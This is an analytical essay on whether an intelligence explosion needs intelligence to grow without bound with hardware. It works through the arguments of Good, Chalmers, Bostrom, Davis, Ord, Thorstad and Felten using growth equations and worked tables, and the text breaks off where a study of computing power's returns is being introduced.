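# Does an Intelligence Explosion Require Intelligence to Scale Without Bound with Hardware? The Argument and the Evidence from Brains

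## The intelligence explosion argument and the objection about scaling

An intelligence explosion is a rapid, accelerating rise in machine intelligence to far beyond the human level, in which machines do the work of improving machines. The idea, which dates from the 1960s, is that people build an AI system that is good at designing AI systems, that system helps to build a more capable successor, and the successor does the same. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement and its possible end point superintelligence, meaning intelligence far above that of the most capable humans.

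Parts of the loop already exist. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) lists AI systems that have found better algorithms for training neural networks, designed a faster way to multiply matrices, written code for new AI systems and run experiments to improve them. These examples don't settle whether such help can build up into an explosion. One long-running objection is that engineers can make computers very large, but intelligence may not grow with them. Elephants seem to support this objection, because they have bigger brains than people without being more intelligent.

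### Good's argument and Chalmers's premises

The statistician I. J. Good gave the argument its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that would leave human intelligence far behind.

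The step from "better than any human at design" to "able to design something better than humans could" is short. An explosion also requires the process to repeat, which Ord points out that Good left implicit. Good did not say how large each improvement would be or claim that improvements would continue forever. He also did not assume that a bigger computer would be enough to start the process. He thought that designing an ultraintelligent machine would require a better understanding of the human brain, human thought, or both, and much of his paper is a theory of how groups of neurons store memory and meaning.

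Forty-five years later the philosopher David Chalmers set the argument out in numbered premises, so that an opponent would have to say which one was false. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for artificial intelligence above the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for superintelligence, which he places at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. The premises then run:

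1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

It follows that there will be superintelligence before too long. Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He adds the condition "absent defeaters" to every line of the argument. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban, or a lack of interest.

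Chalmers gives two main reasons to expect human-level AI. The brain appears to be a machine, which engineers could in principle emulate, and evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should be able to produce it too. The move from AI to AI+ depends on how people build the first system. Reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but getting better at reproduction does not produce more intelligent children, and a more exact emulation of a brain only matches that brain more closely. Programmers can, however, improve a learning algorithm and run it for longer. Chalmers expects the first AI either to come from such an extendible method or to help people find one soon afterwards.

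The move from AI+ to AI++ restates Good's reasoning as an induction. If δ is the gap in intelligence between the first AI+ and its creator, and each system can create a successor better than itself by at least δ, then enough steps lead to superintelligence. The argument depends mostly on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, the assumption that a gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. He says this is perhaps the most promising place for an opponent to attack.

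Hardware plays a small part in Chalmers's argument. Writing in 2010, he thought the main bottleneck on the way to AI was software, because nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. He brings in fast hardware at the AI+ stage to support the words "soon after", because systems that run on machines much faster than brains should get through each round of design more quickly. This is a claim about pace, and the induction itself contains no premise about size.

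### Bostrom's rate of improvement

Pace was the main concern of Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the subject to a wide readership. He asked how long the passage from human-level machines to superintelligence would take, and he put the answer as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

or, with I for intelligence, t for time, O for optimisation power and R for recalcitrance, dI/dt = O/R. Optimisation power is the design effort going into the system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement, or how much effort a given gain costs. Intelligence rises quickly if a great deal of skilled effort goes in, or if the system is easy to improve, or both.

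The feedback enters through O. Early on, most of the effort comes from human programmers and from the wider world of research. As the system becomes more capable it contributes more, until at a point that Bostrom calls the crossover it does most of the work on itself. Suppose, to take his simplest case, that from then on all the effort comes from the system and that the effort equals its intelligence, so that O = I. With constant recalcitrance the rate of improvement is then proportional to the level already reached, and growth is exponential. If recalcitrance instead rises exactly in step with intelligence, the two cancel and progress is steady. If it rises faster than that, progress slows down. A fast rise therefore does not require improvement to stay easy. It requires the difficulty to grow more slowly than the effort. (In another of Bostrom's examples recalcitrance falls as intelligence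 rises, and the curve passes every finite level within eighteen months.)

Hardware can affect either half of the ratio, though it has no separate term. More computers can run more artificial researchers, which raises O. If a system gets better simply by running on a larger machine, then buying the machine is an easy improvement, and R is low for as long as the money lasts. Bostrom used both ideas. He thought that recalcitrance might drop around the human level partly because of what he called an overhang, a stock of computing power or written knowledge that already exists when the right software arrives.

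One commenter in *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics*, a reading-group discussion of his book, called the case for a fast rise weak. The commenter argued that overhangs are one-off events and that people had probably used up both kinds already. The argument then depended on growth in optimisation power. The criticism seems fair as far as it goes, because idle computers can give the process a push, but only the feedback could keep it accelerating.

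### Davis's objection

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, reviewed Bostrom's book in October 2014 in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (Davis, 2014). He praised the book's survey of the routes to machine intelligence, then went through the assumptions he thought unsound. The first was that intelligence is "a potentially infinite quantity" with "a well-defined, one-dimensional value".

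Davis qualified the word "infinite" in a footnote, writing that he meant a quantity bounded only by the finite size of the universe and similar cosmological considerations. He was objecting that intelligence, as Bostrom describes it, has no ceiling anywhere near the range that matters. He was not accusing Bostrom of believing in literally infinite minds. A limit set by the size of the universe would not reassure anyone worried about the next hundred years.

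"One-dimensional" means that a single number captures how intelligent a system is, so that one can rank any two systems and say how far apart they are. A differential equation for I assumes that such a number exists. Davis expected Bostrom to reply that this was a simplification to keep the analysis concrete. But Davis wrote that the argument "depends rather strongly on this idealization", and that without it there is significantly less reason to expect a quick passage from human to superhuman intelligence.

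He did not say which step fails, but there are several possibilities. If intelligence is a bundle of abilities, a system might become far better at writing code but no better at deciding which experiments are worth running, and the lagging ability would then limit how fast the whole system improves. Or there might be a ceiling a little above the cleverest humans, in which case the feedback loop could work and still stop early. Feedback would not guarantee a long, accelerating rise in intelligence in either case.

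Davis allowed that processing speed, brain size and the size of various kinds of memory are connected with intelligence and are plain numbers that can become very large. But nobody knows how they relate to intelligence. There is no useful measure, or even definition, of intelligence across animal species to compare them with, and among people they do not seem to have much to do with differences in intelligence. Davis took Bostrom to be claiming that a machine of human intelligence becomes a superintelligence once it is made faster and bigger. He replied that greater speed only saves time, and he wondered whether the bigger supercomputer might be to a human as an elephant is to a mouse.

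This reading of Bostrom is somewhat too strong. Bostrom did think that, given human-level software, extra computers would make it easy to run more copies or to run the software faster. But he described using computing power to improve the quality of its thinking as less straightforward. Davis's underlying point still holds. Anyone who argues from growth in hardware to growth in intelligence needs to explain how one produces the other, and the fact that both can increase does not explain this.

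### Bensinger's reply

Rob Bensinger replied to Davis in 2015 in *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI. He first objected that Davis had attributed stronger claims to Bostrom than the book makes. Bostrom offers his equations as illustrations. Beside the eighteen-month curve, he notes that its assumptions would fail as the system approached the physical limits of information processing, if not sooner. He also says that a profile of many abilities could replace the single scale of intelligence.

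This is a good answer to the charge of infinity, and Davis's footnote had already conceded part of it. Both men accept that a limit exists, but they leave open how far above the human level it lies and how hard progress becomes on the way there.

Bensinger answered the charge that the argument treats intelligence as one-dimensional by restating it without the word "intelligence", using a version borrowed from Chalmers. This version doesn't require ranking mice, people and computers on one scale. It uses two abilities, G and H. A system with more G can build systems with proportionately more G again, and programming ability is the obvious candidate. H is an ability that people care about for its own sake, such as some form of reasoning, and a large enough rise in G is assumed always to bring some rise in H. If humans can build systems with more G than they have themselves, G will explode unless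 something prevents it, and H will rise too.

The restatement is logically valid, and it makes the factual assumptions easier to see. Programming ability must amplify itself, and the other abilities must increase with it. Chalmers says neither is obvious. Abilities that are correlated in humans may not be correlated in machines, and he finds the link to design ability more plausible for the capacity to do science than for the capacity to be happy. Bensinger also leaves open whether self-improvement would cascade or repeatedly stall, and whether the most important abilities would keep up with the one that is exploding. He thinks vague terms can still be useful. He imagines a Sumerian merchant, soon after the invention of writing, who predicts that writing will make "society's knowledge level" grow at an accelerating rate. The merchant is roughly right, though he has no way to measure that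 level. The story shows that a prediction can be sound without a well-defined quantity behind it, but the example was chosen with hindsight, and many other merchants must have had theories about accelerating growth that proved wrong.

### Hardware, software, speed and copies

This exchange raises two questions, and evidence about one is easily mistaken for an answer to the other. The logical question is what relation between hardware and intelligence the argument requires. The factual question is what brains show about that relation. Someone could accept everything zoologists report about elephants and still ask whether Good or Chalmers ever assumed anything that contradicts it. Equally, even if brain size and intelligence were closely linked, that would not by itself show that machines can improve machines without stalling.

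Both questions become muddled when "more computing power" is used to mean several things. Hardware is the physical means of thinking, such as processors and memory in a machine or neurons and their connections in a brain. Software is the algorithms that run on the hardware, together with whatever the system has learned. Speed is how quickly the system completes a given piece of thinking. The number of copies is how many instances of the same system run at the same time.

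A laboratory with one artificial researcher running on one computer could spend money to improve it in four ways. A processor twice as fast would produce the same results in half the time. A second computer would let the laboratory run two copies, which would help a lot if the work divides neatly and much less if it does not. A larger machine might hold a larger network, which would be a different system and possibly a more intelligent one. A better algorithm could run on the existing hardware. Only the larger network tests the idea that intelligence grows with the size of the brain or network.

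Chalmers stipulates that an increase in speed with no other relevant change does not count as an increase in intelligence. He treats a "speed explosion" as logically independent of an intelligence explosion, and he also mentions a "population explosion" of artificial researchers. Recent economic models often combine these kinds of growth. In the models that Ord discusses, the total amount of AI labour is L = C × A, where C is the computing power devoted to research and A is the efficiency with which the AI uses it. Doubling either one doubles the labour, even if no single system has become any cleverer. Ord therefore calls the result a labour explosion or an efficiency explosion, and he thinks an actual intelligence explosion still has to be modelled.

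*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines whether an explosion could happen even without new hardware, through software improvements alone. The answer depends in large part on whether more thinking can make up for a shortage of computers to run experiments on, for instance by choosing experiments more carefully.

Hardware and software are not cleanly separated in a brain. Its wiring is part of its hardware, but also holds much of what would be software in a machine. An elephant's brain is larger than a mouse's and organised differently, so a comparison between the two varies both size and organisation.

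## Whether an explosion needs intelligence without an upper limit

Davis objected that the argument treats intelligence as potentially infinite. Some mathematical versions of the argument contain a curve that goes to infinity, usually on a definite date. But a quantity can grow very fast for a while and then stop. Whether an explosion needs unlimited intelligence depends on the kind of growth it requires.

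### Kinds of growth

Ord starts from an equation that economists often use for processes that feed on themselves:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is some measure of an AI system's capability, t is time and k is a constant that sets the pace. The exponent r describes how strongly current capability affects the speed of further improvement. If r = 0, capability has no effect, and A grows at a constant rate. If r = 1, doubling A doubles the speed of improvement, and if r = 2, doubling A quadruples it.

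When r = 1, A grows exponentially, and every doubling takes the same time. When r is below 1, A still grows forever, but each doubling takes longer than the one before. When r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the doubling times shrink quickly enough to add up to a finite total, so A passes every finite level before a fixed date. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity, meaning that the curve has a vertical asymptote, and Ord calls this kind of growth "singular".

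The table shows how much r matters. In each row, A starts at 1 and k is 1/18 per month, so all four curves start growing at the same rate.

| r | First three doublings, in months | Time for A to reach 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18, 36, 72 | about 1,500 years |
| 1/2 | 14.9, 21.1, 29.8 | about 92 years |
| 1 | 12.5, 12.5, 12.5 | a little over 10 years |
| 2 | 9, 4.5, 2.25 | just under 18 months |

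Growth is super-exponential if its percentage rate keeps rising and eventually exceeds any fixed rate. S-shaped growth begins like an exponential and then levels off. The standard equation for it is dA/dt = kA − kA²/K, where K is the ceiling. While A is small, the second term hardly matters, but as A approaches K, it cancels the first and growth stops.

### Bostrom's eighteen-month curve

The best-known singular curve in this debate, meaning one that reaches infinity in finite time, comes from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He supposed that people put constant effort into improving a system and that its capability doubles every 18 months, roughly the historical rate for computer hardware and software improvements combined. If constant effort produces larger and larger gains, the system must be getting easier to improve, so its recalcitrance, or resistance to improvement, falls as 1/I, where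 I is its intelligence. He then added effort from the system itself, equal to its intelligence.

The philosopher David Thorstad reports in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022) that on this model intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and goes to infinity at 18 months. One equation that yields these figures is dI/dt = cI(1 + I), with c = (ln 2)/18 per month. In the brackets, 1 stands for the human effort and I for the system's. Without the system's contribution, the equation becomes dI/dt = cI, and intelligence only doubles in 18 months instead of going to infinity.

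Bostrom's caveat that physical limits would break the curve reflects a view he had long held. In an earlier essay, *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, he argued that computing power cannot grow exponentially forever, because a given volume with a given amount of energy can hold only so much information, and expansion into space slower than light adds volume only as the cube of time. He also expected the trend in processors to become an unreliable guide long before anyone reached those absolute limits.

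Thorstad's criticism applies well before any physical limit is reached. Bostrom's case for falling recalcitrance wrongly assumes that past gains came from constant effort. Thorstad cites an economic review that found an eighteenfold drop in the productivity of semiconductor research between 1971 and 2014. Chips kept improving on schedule because the industry used far more labour and capital. Thorstad separately denies that doubling hardware doubles intelligence. If recalcitrance is constant, as in Bostrom's simplest case, intelligence grows but never reaches infinity. I think Thorstad's criticism is right, and the curve that does reach infinity is better read as an illustration of what an equation can do than as a forecast.

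### When growth reaches infinity

With the power-law equation, every super-exponential curve is also singular. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of the equation. He replaces kA^r with f(A), which can be any function of A, so that dA/dt = f(A). A small gain dA then takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up the times for all the gains from the starting level A₀ to infinity gives the date of the singularity:

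t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞

If this integral converges to a finite number, A reaches infinity in finite time. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. He adds that f(A) must stay above zero the whole way, because any level where f(A) is zero is a ceiling at which growth stops.

Starting from A₀ = 1, the integral of 1/A² is 1, which is finite, so f(A) = A² leads to a singularity. The integral of 1/A is log A, which has no upper limit, so exponential growth never reaches infinity. Growth can also be faster than exponential without a singularity, as when f(A) = A log A. The integral is then log(log A), which rises very slowly but still has no upper limit. For A₀ > 1, the solution is A = A₀ raised to the power e^t, which is doubly exponential, so the number of digits in A grows exponentially.

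Ord gives a reason why growth might take this form. Suppose A is the number of AI researchers at work, and each contributes in proportion to log A because they learn a little from one another. Total progress is then proportional to A log A. The range of such functions is narrow, however, since squaring the logarithm, to give A(log A)², brings the singularity back.

The range becomes much wider once the model allows for the time that improvement takes. In a differential equation, every tiny gain feeds back at once, but an AI system has to design, train and test its successor before the successor can contribute anything. Ord calls the time this round takes the generation time. With separate rounds, the model becomes A(n+1) = A(n) + f(A(n)). If f(A) = A² and A starts at 1, it grows to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then past three million. The differential equation with the same f reaches infinity in a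 finite time, but here A is finite after every round, so if each round takes a month, A is finite after any number of months.

To reach infinity by a fixed date, a system would have to complete infinitely many rounds before then, so the rounds must shorten fast enough for their total time to be finite. Rounds of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a year, and so on, add up to one year, but rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, add up to an unlimited time. Under Ord's singularity theorem, A has a singularity if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains in A add up to an infinite one.

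Neither condition can make up for a failure of the other. Ord describes a loop that multiplies A by 2^A in every round while the generation time shrinks as 1/n, where n is the number of the round. A grows extremely fast, but there is no singularity. In another loop, each round adds only 1/n to A, but the generation time shrinks as 1/n^1.01, and the loop reaches a singularity.

Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, described a singularity of this type in 1985. If AI systems do the work of doubling computer speed, each doubling makes them work twice as fast, so the next takes half as long. If the first doubling takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on, the whole series finishes within four years. Ord doubts that real generation times can approach zero. A successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology might take decades to design, and a better way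 of training a large model might take months. An AI system can rewrite the software tools around itself in seconds, but he expects the gains from this alone to run out quickly.

A mathematical singularity therefore needs a quantity without an upper limit. Anyone who predicted that intelligence itself would follow such a curve all the way would be assuming what Davis attacked.

Even then, an infinite measure need not mean infinite intelligence. Ord's example is the average number of tasks a system completes before it makes a mistake. A system that is right 99 per cent of the time averages one mistake in a hundred tasks, and one that is right 99.99 per cent of the time averages one in ten thousand. At 100 per cent the number is infinite, but the system has only become perfectly reliable at tasks of that kind and might still be poor at everything else.

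### A fast rise that ends at a ceiling

Ord is not sure whether anyone working on these models believes that a real quantity will reach infinity. Modellers typically expect the curve to fit for a while, perhaps over a very large range of capability, and then stop fitting. An intelligence explosion in the ordinary sense requires only a rapid, accelerating rise to far beyond human level.

A small calculation shows how little a distant ceiling changes such a rise. Take the singular case r = 2 and add a ceiling at K:

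dA/dt = kA²(1 − A/K)

While A is far below K, the bracket is close to 1 and the ceiling has almost no effect. Let A start at 1, which can stand for the human level, and let k be 1/18 per month. This resembles Bostrom's curve without being the same, since the first doubling takes nine months instead of 7.5. The time to reach any level A satisfies

kt = 1 − 1/A + (1/K) ln[A(1 − 1/K)/(1 − A/K)]

and without a ceiling the last term vanishes. The results, in months, are as follows.

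| Level of A | No ceiling | Ceiling at 1,000 | Ceiling at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 6.00 | 6.01 | 15.89 |
| 10 | 16.20 | 16.24 | never |
| 100 | 17.82 | 17.90 | never |
| 500 | 17.96 | 18.09 | never |
| 900 | 17.98 | 18.14 | never |

With a ceiling at 1,000, A reaches 500 about four days later than it would with no ceiling. An observer could hardly tell the two cases apart until A was hundreds of times its starting value. With a ceiling at 2, the equation and the feedback are the same, but there is no explosion. A takes almost 16 months to rise by half, and it ends at twice its starting value.

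The difference comes from the percentage growth rate, kA(1 − A/K), which rises until A is half of K and then falls. When K is 1,000, the rate rises until A reaches 500, but when K is 2, A starts at the halfway point, so the rate falls from the first day.

These numbers are not evidence about actual machines. They also depend on A being a sensible measure of intelligence, so that a machine with 500 times the human value would be much more intelligent than a human. But they show the difference between the claim that intelligence has no upper limit and the claim that its limit is far above the human level, which Davis's objection conflates.

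Chalmers makes the same allowance in his induction. He grants that one might doubt whether the proportionality thesis holds to infinity, but replies that it only needs to hold for enough steps to reach superintelligence. If superintelligence means a hundredfold increase in intelligence and each system is 10 per cent more intelligent than its creator, 49 steps are enough.

An explosion could also fail much earlier. Chalmers considers a sequence in which a 10 per cent improvement leads to one of 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Each system is better than its creator, but the total improvement is only about 21 per cent. The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected to Chalmers's argument because a series of shrinking increases can approach a limit. In his reply, Chalmers pointed out that his definitions require each increase to be at least a fixed size, δ. That answers the logical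 objection, but it leaves open whether real systems would keep improving by that much.

Runaway growth has occurred both with a high limit and with a low one. *machine learning futures 6* (2016), an essay on Bostrom's book, gives the example of machine tools. Engineers long ago began making tools that could make other tools, and the results became far more precise than anything a person could make by hand. Physics still sets a limit, because nobody can machine a part with no error at all, but human precision happened to be far below that limit.

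World population growth, by contrast, has slowed. The population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and Thorstad notes that for much of that time it grew exponentially or faster. A well-known model published in 1960 had it reaching infinity in 2026, a year that has now come. In the United Nations projection that Thorstad cites, the total levels off at around 11 billion by 2100, less than three times the 1975 figure.

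### What could stop the rise

Ord distinguishes several limits on intelligence, which could be at very different levels. The highest is the limit of intelligence itself. Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments to learn about the world, could lose a game to an opponent with a large enough advantage, and could not predict every chaotic system. The next limit down is how much intelligence a given stock of resources can support. A civilisation with one star has fewer resources than one with a galaxy, and expansion beyond the solar system would be slow.

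Other ceilings come from the technology in use. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network far short of the best possible algorithm. Training data can also run out, particularly for skills that people have never put into words. The process might also stall early because of a weakness in the AI system that began it. Ord warns that discussions of explosions often tacitly assume that the rise would end only at the limits of intelligence itself. If it ended at a lower ceiling, the resulting system could be far from all-knowing, and different explosions could end at different levels.

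Thorstad describes one way a low ceiling can arise. If nobody can speed up one part of an algorithm, that part limits how much faster the whole algorithm can run. For example, if nine-tenths of the work becomes almost instant and the remaining tenth stays as slow as it was, the algorithm runs only ten times faster. The same could apply to self-improvement if it depends on mining materials or building factories. Engineers can sometimes find a way around the slow part, so the bottleneck need not be permanent, but removing it takes time.

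A limit on speed can also end the most explosive phase before A gets close to a ceiling. Suppose that each round of improvement raises A by 10 per cent, that the first round takes a year, and that each later round takes 10 per cent less time than the last. The rounds would take ten years in total, so by Ord's theorem A would have a singularity at that date. Now suppose that no round can take less than a month. The rounds reach that minimum after about nine years, when A is only about ten times its starting value. From then on A grows exponentially, roughly tripling every year, so there is no singularity.

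Ord thinks progress could plausibly go through four stages. At first, human researchers produce exponential growth. As AI systems take over more of the research, the generation time falls towards machine speeds and growth becomes super-exponential. Once the generation time can fall no further, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate than in the first stage. Eventually A nears a ceiling and growth slows, giving an S-shaped curve. The singular equations might describe the period of falling generation times quite well but be useless before and after it.

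A rise in intelligence may be dangerous even without the super-exponential phase. Ord points out that if AI systems made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve of progress, the world would get a decade's progress every year.

### How high the ceiling might be

Chalmers accepts that physics limits intelligence. If the known laws are right, or if energy is finite, neither speed nor intelligence can increase forever. But he sees little reason to think humans are close to the limit. Evolution produced human intelligence only recently, and it would be a surprising coincidence if it had already reached the maximum. In his reply to McDermott, he adds that the space of possible computations is vast and evolution is unlikely to have come close to exhausting it.

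Even if this is right, humans might be stuck on a local peak, from which every small change leads downwards even though higher peaks exist elsewhere. Chalmers thinks this unlikely because a mind can vary in an enormous number of ways, and a small change in any of them would have to fail to bring an improvement. Designers, unlike evolution, can also notice a promising kind of system that is quite different from the present one and build it directly, which he calls "hill-leaping".

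These are reasonable arguments against a ceiling exactly at the human level, but weaker arguments for a ceiling far above it. If the limit were one and a half times human intelligence, superintelligence in Chalmers's sense would be impossible even though evolution had not reached the maximum. He says he would be surprised if humans were even close to the maximum, though he admits he has no knockdown argument that superintelligence is possible.

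Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. He disputes the accelerating growth that is supposed to follow. He considers it an extraordinary claim that this growth would last long enough to put machines as far above humans as humans are above mice, and he places the burden of proof on those who make it. In his view, showing that such growth is physically possible or has happened for a short time isn't enough.

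Thorstad finds very little of the required evidence in Chalmers, who supports the proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. Chalmers suggests that a fairly small difference in ability explains why Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single data point from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. It also concerns Turing's skill as a designer, which is not the same as his intelligence, since some of his contemporaries may have been more intelligent and designed no computers.

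The criticism of the Turing example is convincing, because a single early success cannot show that returns stay high over dozens of rounds. The wider demand for proof is harder to apply, because confident sceptics would have to meet it too. Accelerating growth can end early, as the failed population forecast shows, but it can also go far past human ability before it ends, as it did with machine tools. Neither case shows where the ceiling on machine intelligence is.

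Measurement may not settle the matter in advance either. Ord shows that growth over a limited period cannot establish whether a process will reach a singularity, because the blow-up condition depends on f(A) at every level, including levels no system has reached. For example, if capability rose by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next, 30 per cent in the month after that, and so on forever, it would never reach a singularity, although the first few months might suggest that it would. Increasing returns are some evidence for an explosion and decreasing returns some evidence against it, but returns can change at higher levels of capability.

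The height of the ceiling and the shape of the curve below it are therefore independent unknowns. With the ceiling still at 1,000 and the same starting pace as in the earlier example, A reaches 500 in about 18 months if the exponent r is 2. If r is 1, it takes a little over ten years, which would still satisfy Chalmers's "within decades". If r is 1/2, it takes about 81 years, and the percentage rate of improvement falls throughout.

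## How much intelligence must gain from added hardware

The exponent r describes the whole loop and doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from hardware. Davis's objection is about hardware, so it helps to examine the parts of the loop separately.

### Two links in the loop

Suppose that a system can improve only by getting more hardware. Whether an intelligence explosion occurs then depends on two links together. The first is the returns to hardware, meaning how much cognitive performance rises when someone adds hardware and changes nothing else. The second is the effect of intelligence on how fast the system designs and builds more hardware. Davis doubted the first link.

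Intelligence could rise without limit even if its link to hardware were very weak. Suppose I = ln H, where I is the level of intelligence and ln H is the natural logarithm of the amount of hardware. Each further unit of I then requires multiplying the hardware by about 2.7, and going from I = 1 to I = 10 requires multiplying it by about 8,100. Returns diminish strongly at every level, but I has no ceiling because a logarithm has no upper limit.

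Now combine this weak link with three different assumptions about what intelligence does for the building of hardware.

- **dH/dt = kI.** Each unit of intelligence adds a fixed amount of hardware per year. Hardware grows roughly as t ln t, barely faster than linearly, and intelligence rises only as the logarithm of time.
- **dH/dt = kIH.** Each unit of intelligence adds a fixed percentage to the hardware per year. The percentage growth rate of H is also the rate at which ln H rises, so dI/dt = kI. Intelligence grows exponentially and hardware grows doubly exponentially.
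- **dH/dt = k·e^(cI), with c above 1.** Each extra unit of intelligence multiplies the speed of building by e^c. Since e^I = H, the equation becomes dH/dt = kH^c. Hardware then has a finite-time singularity, and so does its logarithm, I.

The table shows how long I takes to reach three levels, starting from 1. In each column, c is 2 and k is set so that hardware initially grows by 10 per cent a year.

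| Level of I | dH/dt = kI | dH/dt = kIH | dH/dt = k·e^(2I) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 years | 6.9 years | 6.3 years |
| 5 | 141 years | 16 years | 9.8 years |
| 10 | about 9,200 years | 23 years | half a day under 10 years |

The returns to hardware are equally poor in all three columns. In the last column, each additional unit of intelligence requires 2.7 times as much hardware but makes building 7.4 times faster, so each unit arrives sooner than the one before. If c were 1, the two factors would cancel and intelligence would rise at a steady pace. Diminishing returns to hardware therefore don't rule out an explosion, as long as intelligence speeds up building by more than enough to offset them.

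The amount of hardware is a serious problem, though. With dH/dt = kIH, I reaches 100 in 46 years, but by then the hardware has grown by a factor of about 10^43. Thorstad makes the general point that if intelligence grows more slowly than hardware, exponential growth in intelligence requires faster-than-exponential growth in hardware. With returns this poor, a loop that ran on hardware alone would soon exhaust the available materials and energy. How far intelligence could rise before then depends on how much intelligence each unit of I represents.

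A ceiling on intelligence changes the result. Suppose that I follows ln H until it reaches 3 and then stops, while hardware continues to grow by dH/dt = kIH. Intelligence reaches its maximum after 11 years. Hardware then doubles every 2.3 years, and over the next half century it grows by a factor of more than three million, but the system gets no more intelligent. Davis's elephant example suggests this outcome, which could happen even if machines built all the hardware.

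### The proportionality thesis

Chalmers's proportionality thesis is that a gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in design ability. He compares a designer's intelligence with that of the best system the designer could create, whether the improvement comes from hardware or software, so the thesis doesn't separate the two links.

Chalmers also gives a formal version, in which if one system has more of some ability than another, the best system it can create must exceed the best the other can create by at least the same ratio. For example, if people at level 1 can build a system at level 1.1, that system must be able to build one at level 1.21 or higher. In economists' terms, the thesis requires an elasticity of at least 1, where elasticity is the percentage change in an output for a one per cent change in an input.

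Chalmers lists several ways in which the thesis could fail. There may be an upper limit to intelligence. Returns may diminish, so that each gain leads to a smaller one. Intelligence may not go along with design ability, so a more intelligent system need not be a better designer. The process might also fail at the start if higher levels of intelligence exist but humans are not clever enough to build anything that reaches them, though he thinks they probably are. He regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious obstacle to self-amplification.

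In his example of gains that start at 10 per cent and halve each time, the final level is

1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × … ≈ 1.214

Three rounds already produce a gain of 18 per cent, and all the remaining rounds together add only about three percentage points.

The pattern is similar if a system at level G can build one at level 1.1 × G^s, where s is the elasticity. With s = 1, every round brings a gain of 10 per cent. With s = 1/2 and a starting level of 1, the first three gains are 10, 4.9 and 2.4 per cent, and the level approaches 1.21. For any s below 1, the limit is 1.1^(1/(1 − s)), which is 2.6 when s is 0.9, 6.7 when s is 0.95 and 117 when s is 0.98.

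A hundredfold rise is therefore possible even if the proportionality thesis is false, but s has to be very close to 1. At 0.98 the rise takes 168 rounds, compared with 49 when s is 1. If the first step is larger, s can be lower. For example, if people could build a system twice as intelligent as themselves, an s of about 0.85 would be enough for a hundredfold rise. Chalmers's assumption is stronger than his conclusion requires, but only slightly if each improvement is small.

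Diminishing returns also need not imply a ceiling. If successive rounds raised intelligence by 10 per cent, then by a half, a third and a quarter of 10 per cent, and so on, intelligence would have no upper limit. But it would take more than 600 rounds to double, so in practice the result would be hard to distinguish from a ceiling.

### Felten's argument from chess

Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, suspects that the returns on machine design are far lower than Chalmers's argument requires. In early 2018 he wrote a series of blog posts for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, one of which graphs the best chess programs' Elo ratings since the 1980s. Under Elo, the standard chess rating system, a player rated 100 points above an opponent can expect to take 64 per cent of the points in their games. The programs' ratings rose along an almost straight line for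 more than 30 years, while computing capacity grew exponentially and the performance of the algorithms grew in a similar way.

Felten asks what would happen if designing machines were like playing chess. Exponential improvement in the intelligence of the designer would then bring only linear improvement in its ability to design. He models this by making the rate of improvement proportional to the logarithm of intelligence:

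dI/dt = k ln I

Intelligence then grows roughly as t ln t, which is far too slow to be an explosion. Between year 100 and year 1,000, for instance, it increases about fifteenfold, compared with tenfold under linear growth.

Felten says that whether machine design works this way is a question for computational complexity theory, which studies how much more one can achieve with more computing resources. From his knowledge of that field, he finds such diminishing returns "very plausible", though he doesn't claim to know that they occur in machine design. He concludes that Good was wrong to write "unquestionably" and that people who predict an explosion have the burden of showing why the feedback would be strong enough.

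Felten's argument refutes the claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, because one coherent alternative is enough to do that, but it is weaker as a forecast. The chess graph shows how performance responded to better computers and algorithms, so it is mostly evidence about the link from hardware to intelligence. It contains no evidence about the link from intelligence to further improvement, because chess programs did not design their successors. Felten assumes by analogy that this second link has the same shape, and his equation avoids an explosion only because of that assumption. If I = ln H, intelligence can still explode even when returns to hardware are as poor as in chess.

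### Five fields in which computing power grew

The main evidence that chess is not a special case comes from *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022), by Neil Thompson, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and his colleagues Shuning Ge and Gabriel Manso. The study covers chess and Go, which are traditional tests of computer performance, and weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration, which are economically important. Earlier research had mostly measured organisations' spending on information technology. Thompson and his colleagues measured computing power directly and estimated how much it had contributed to better results.

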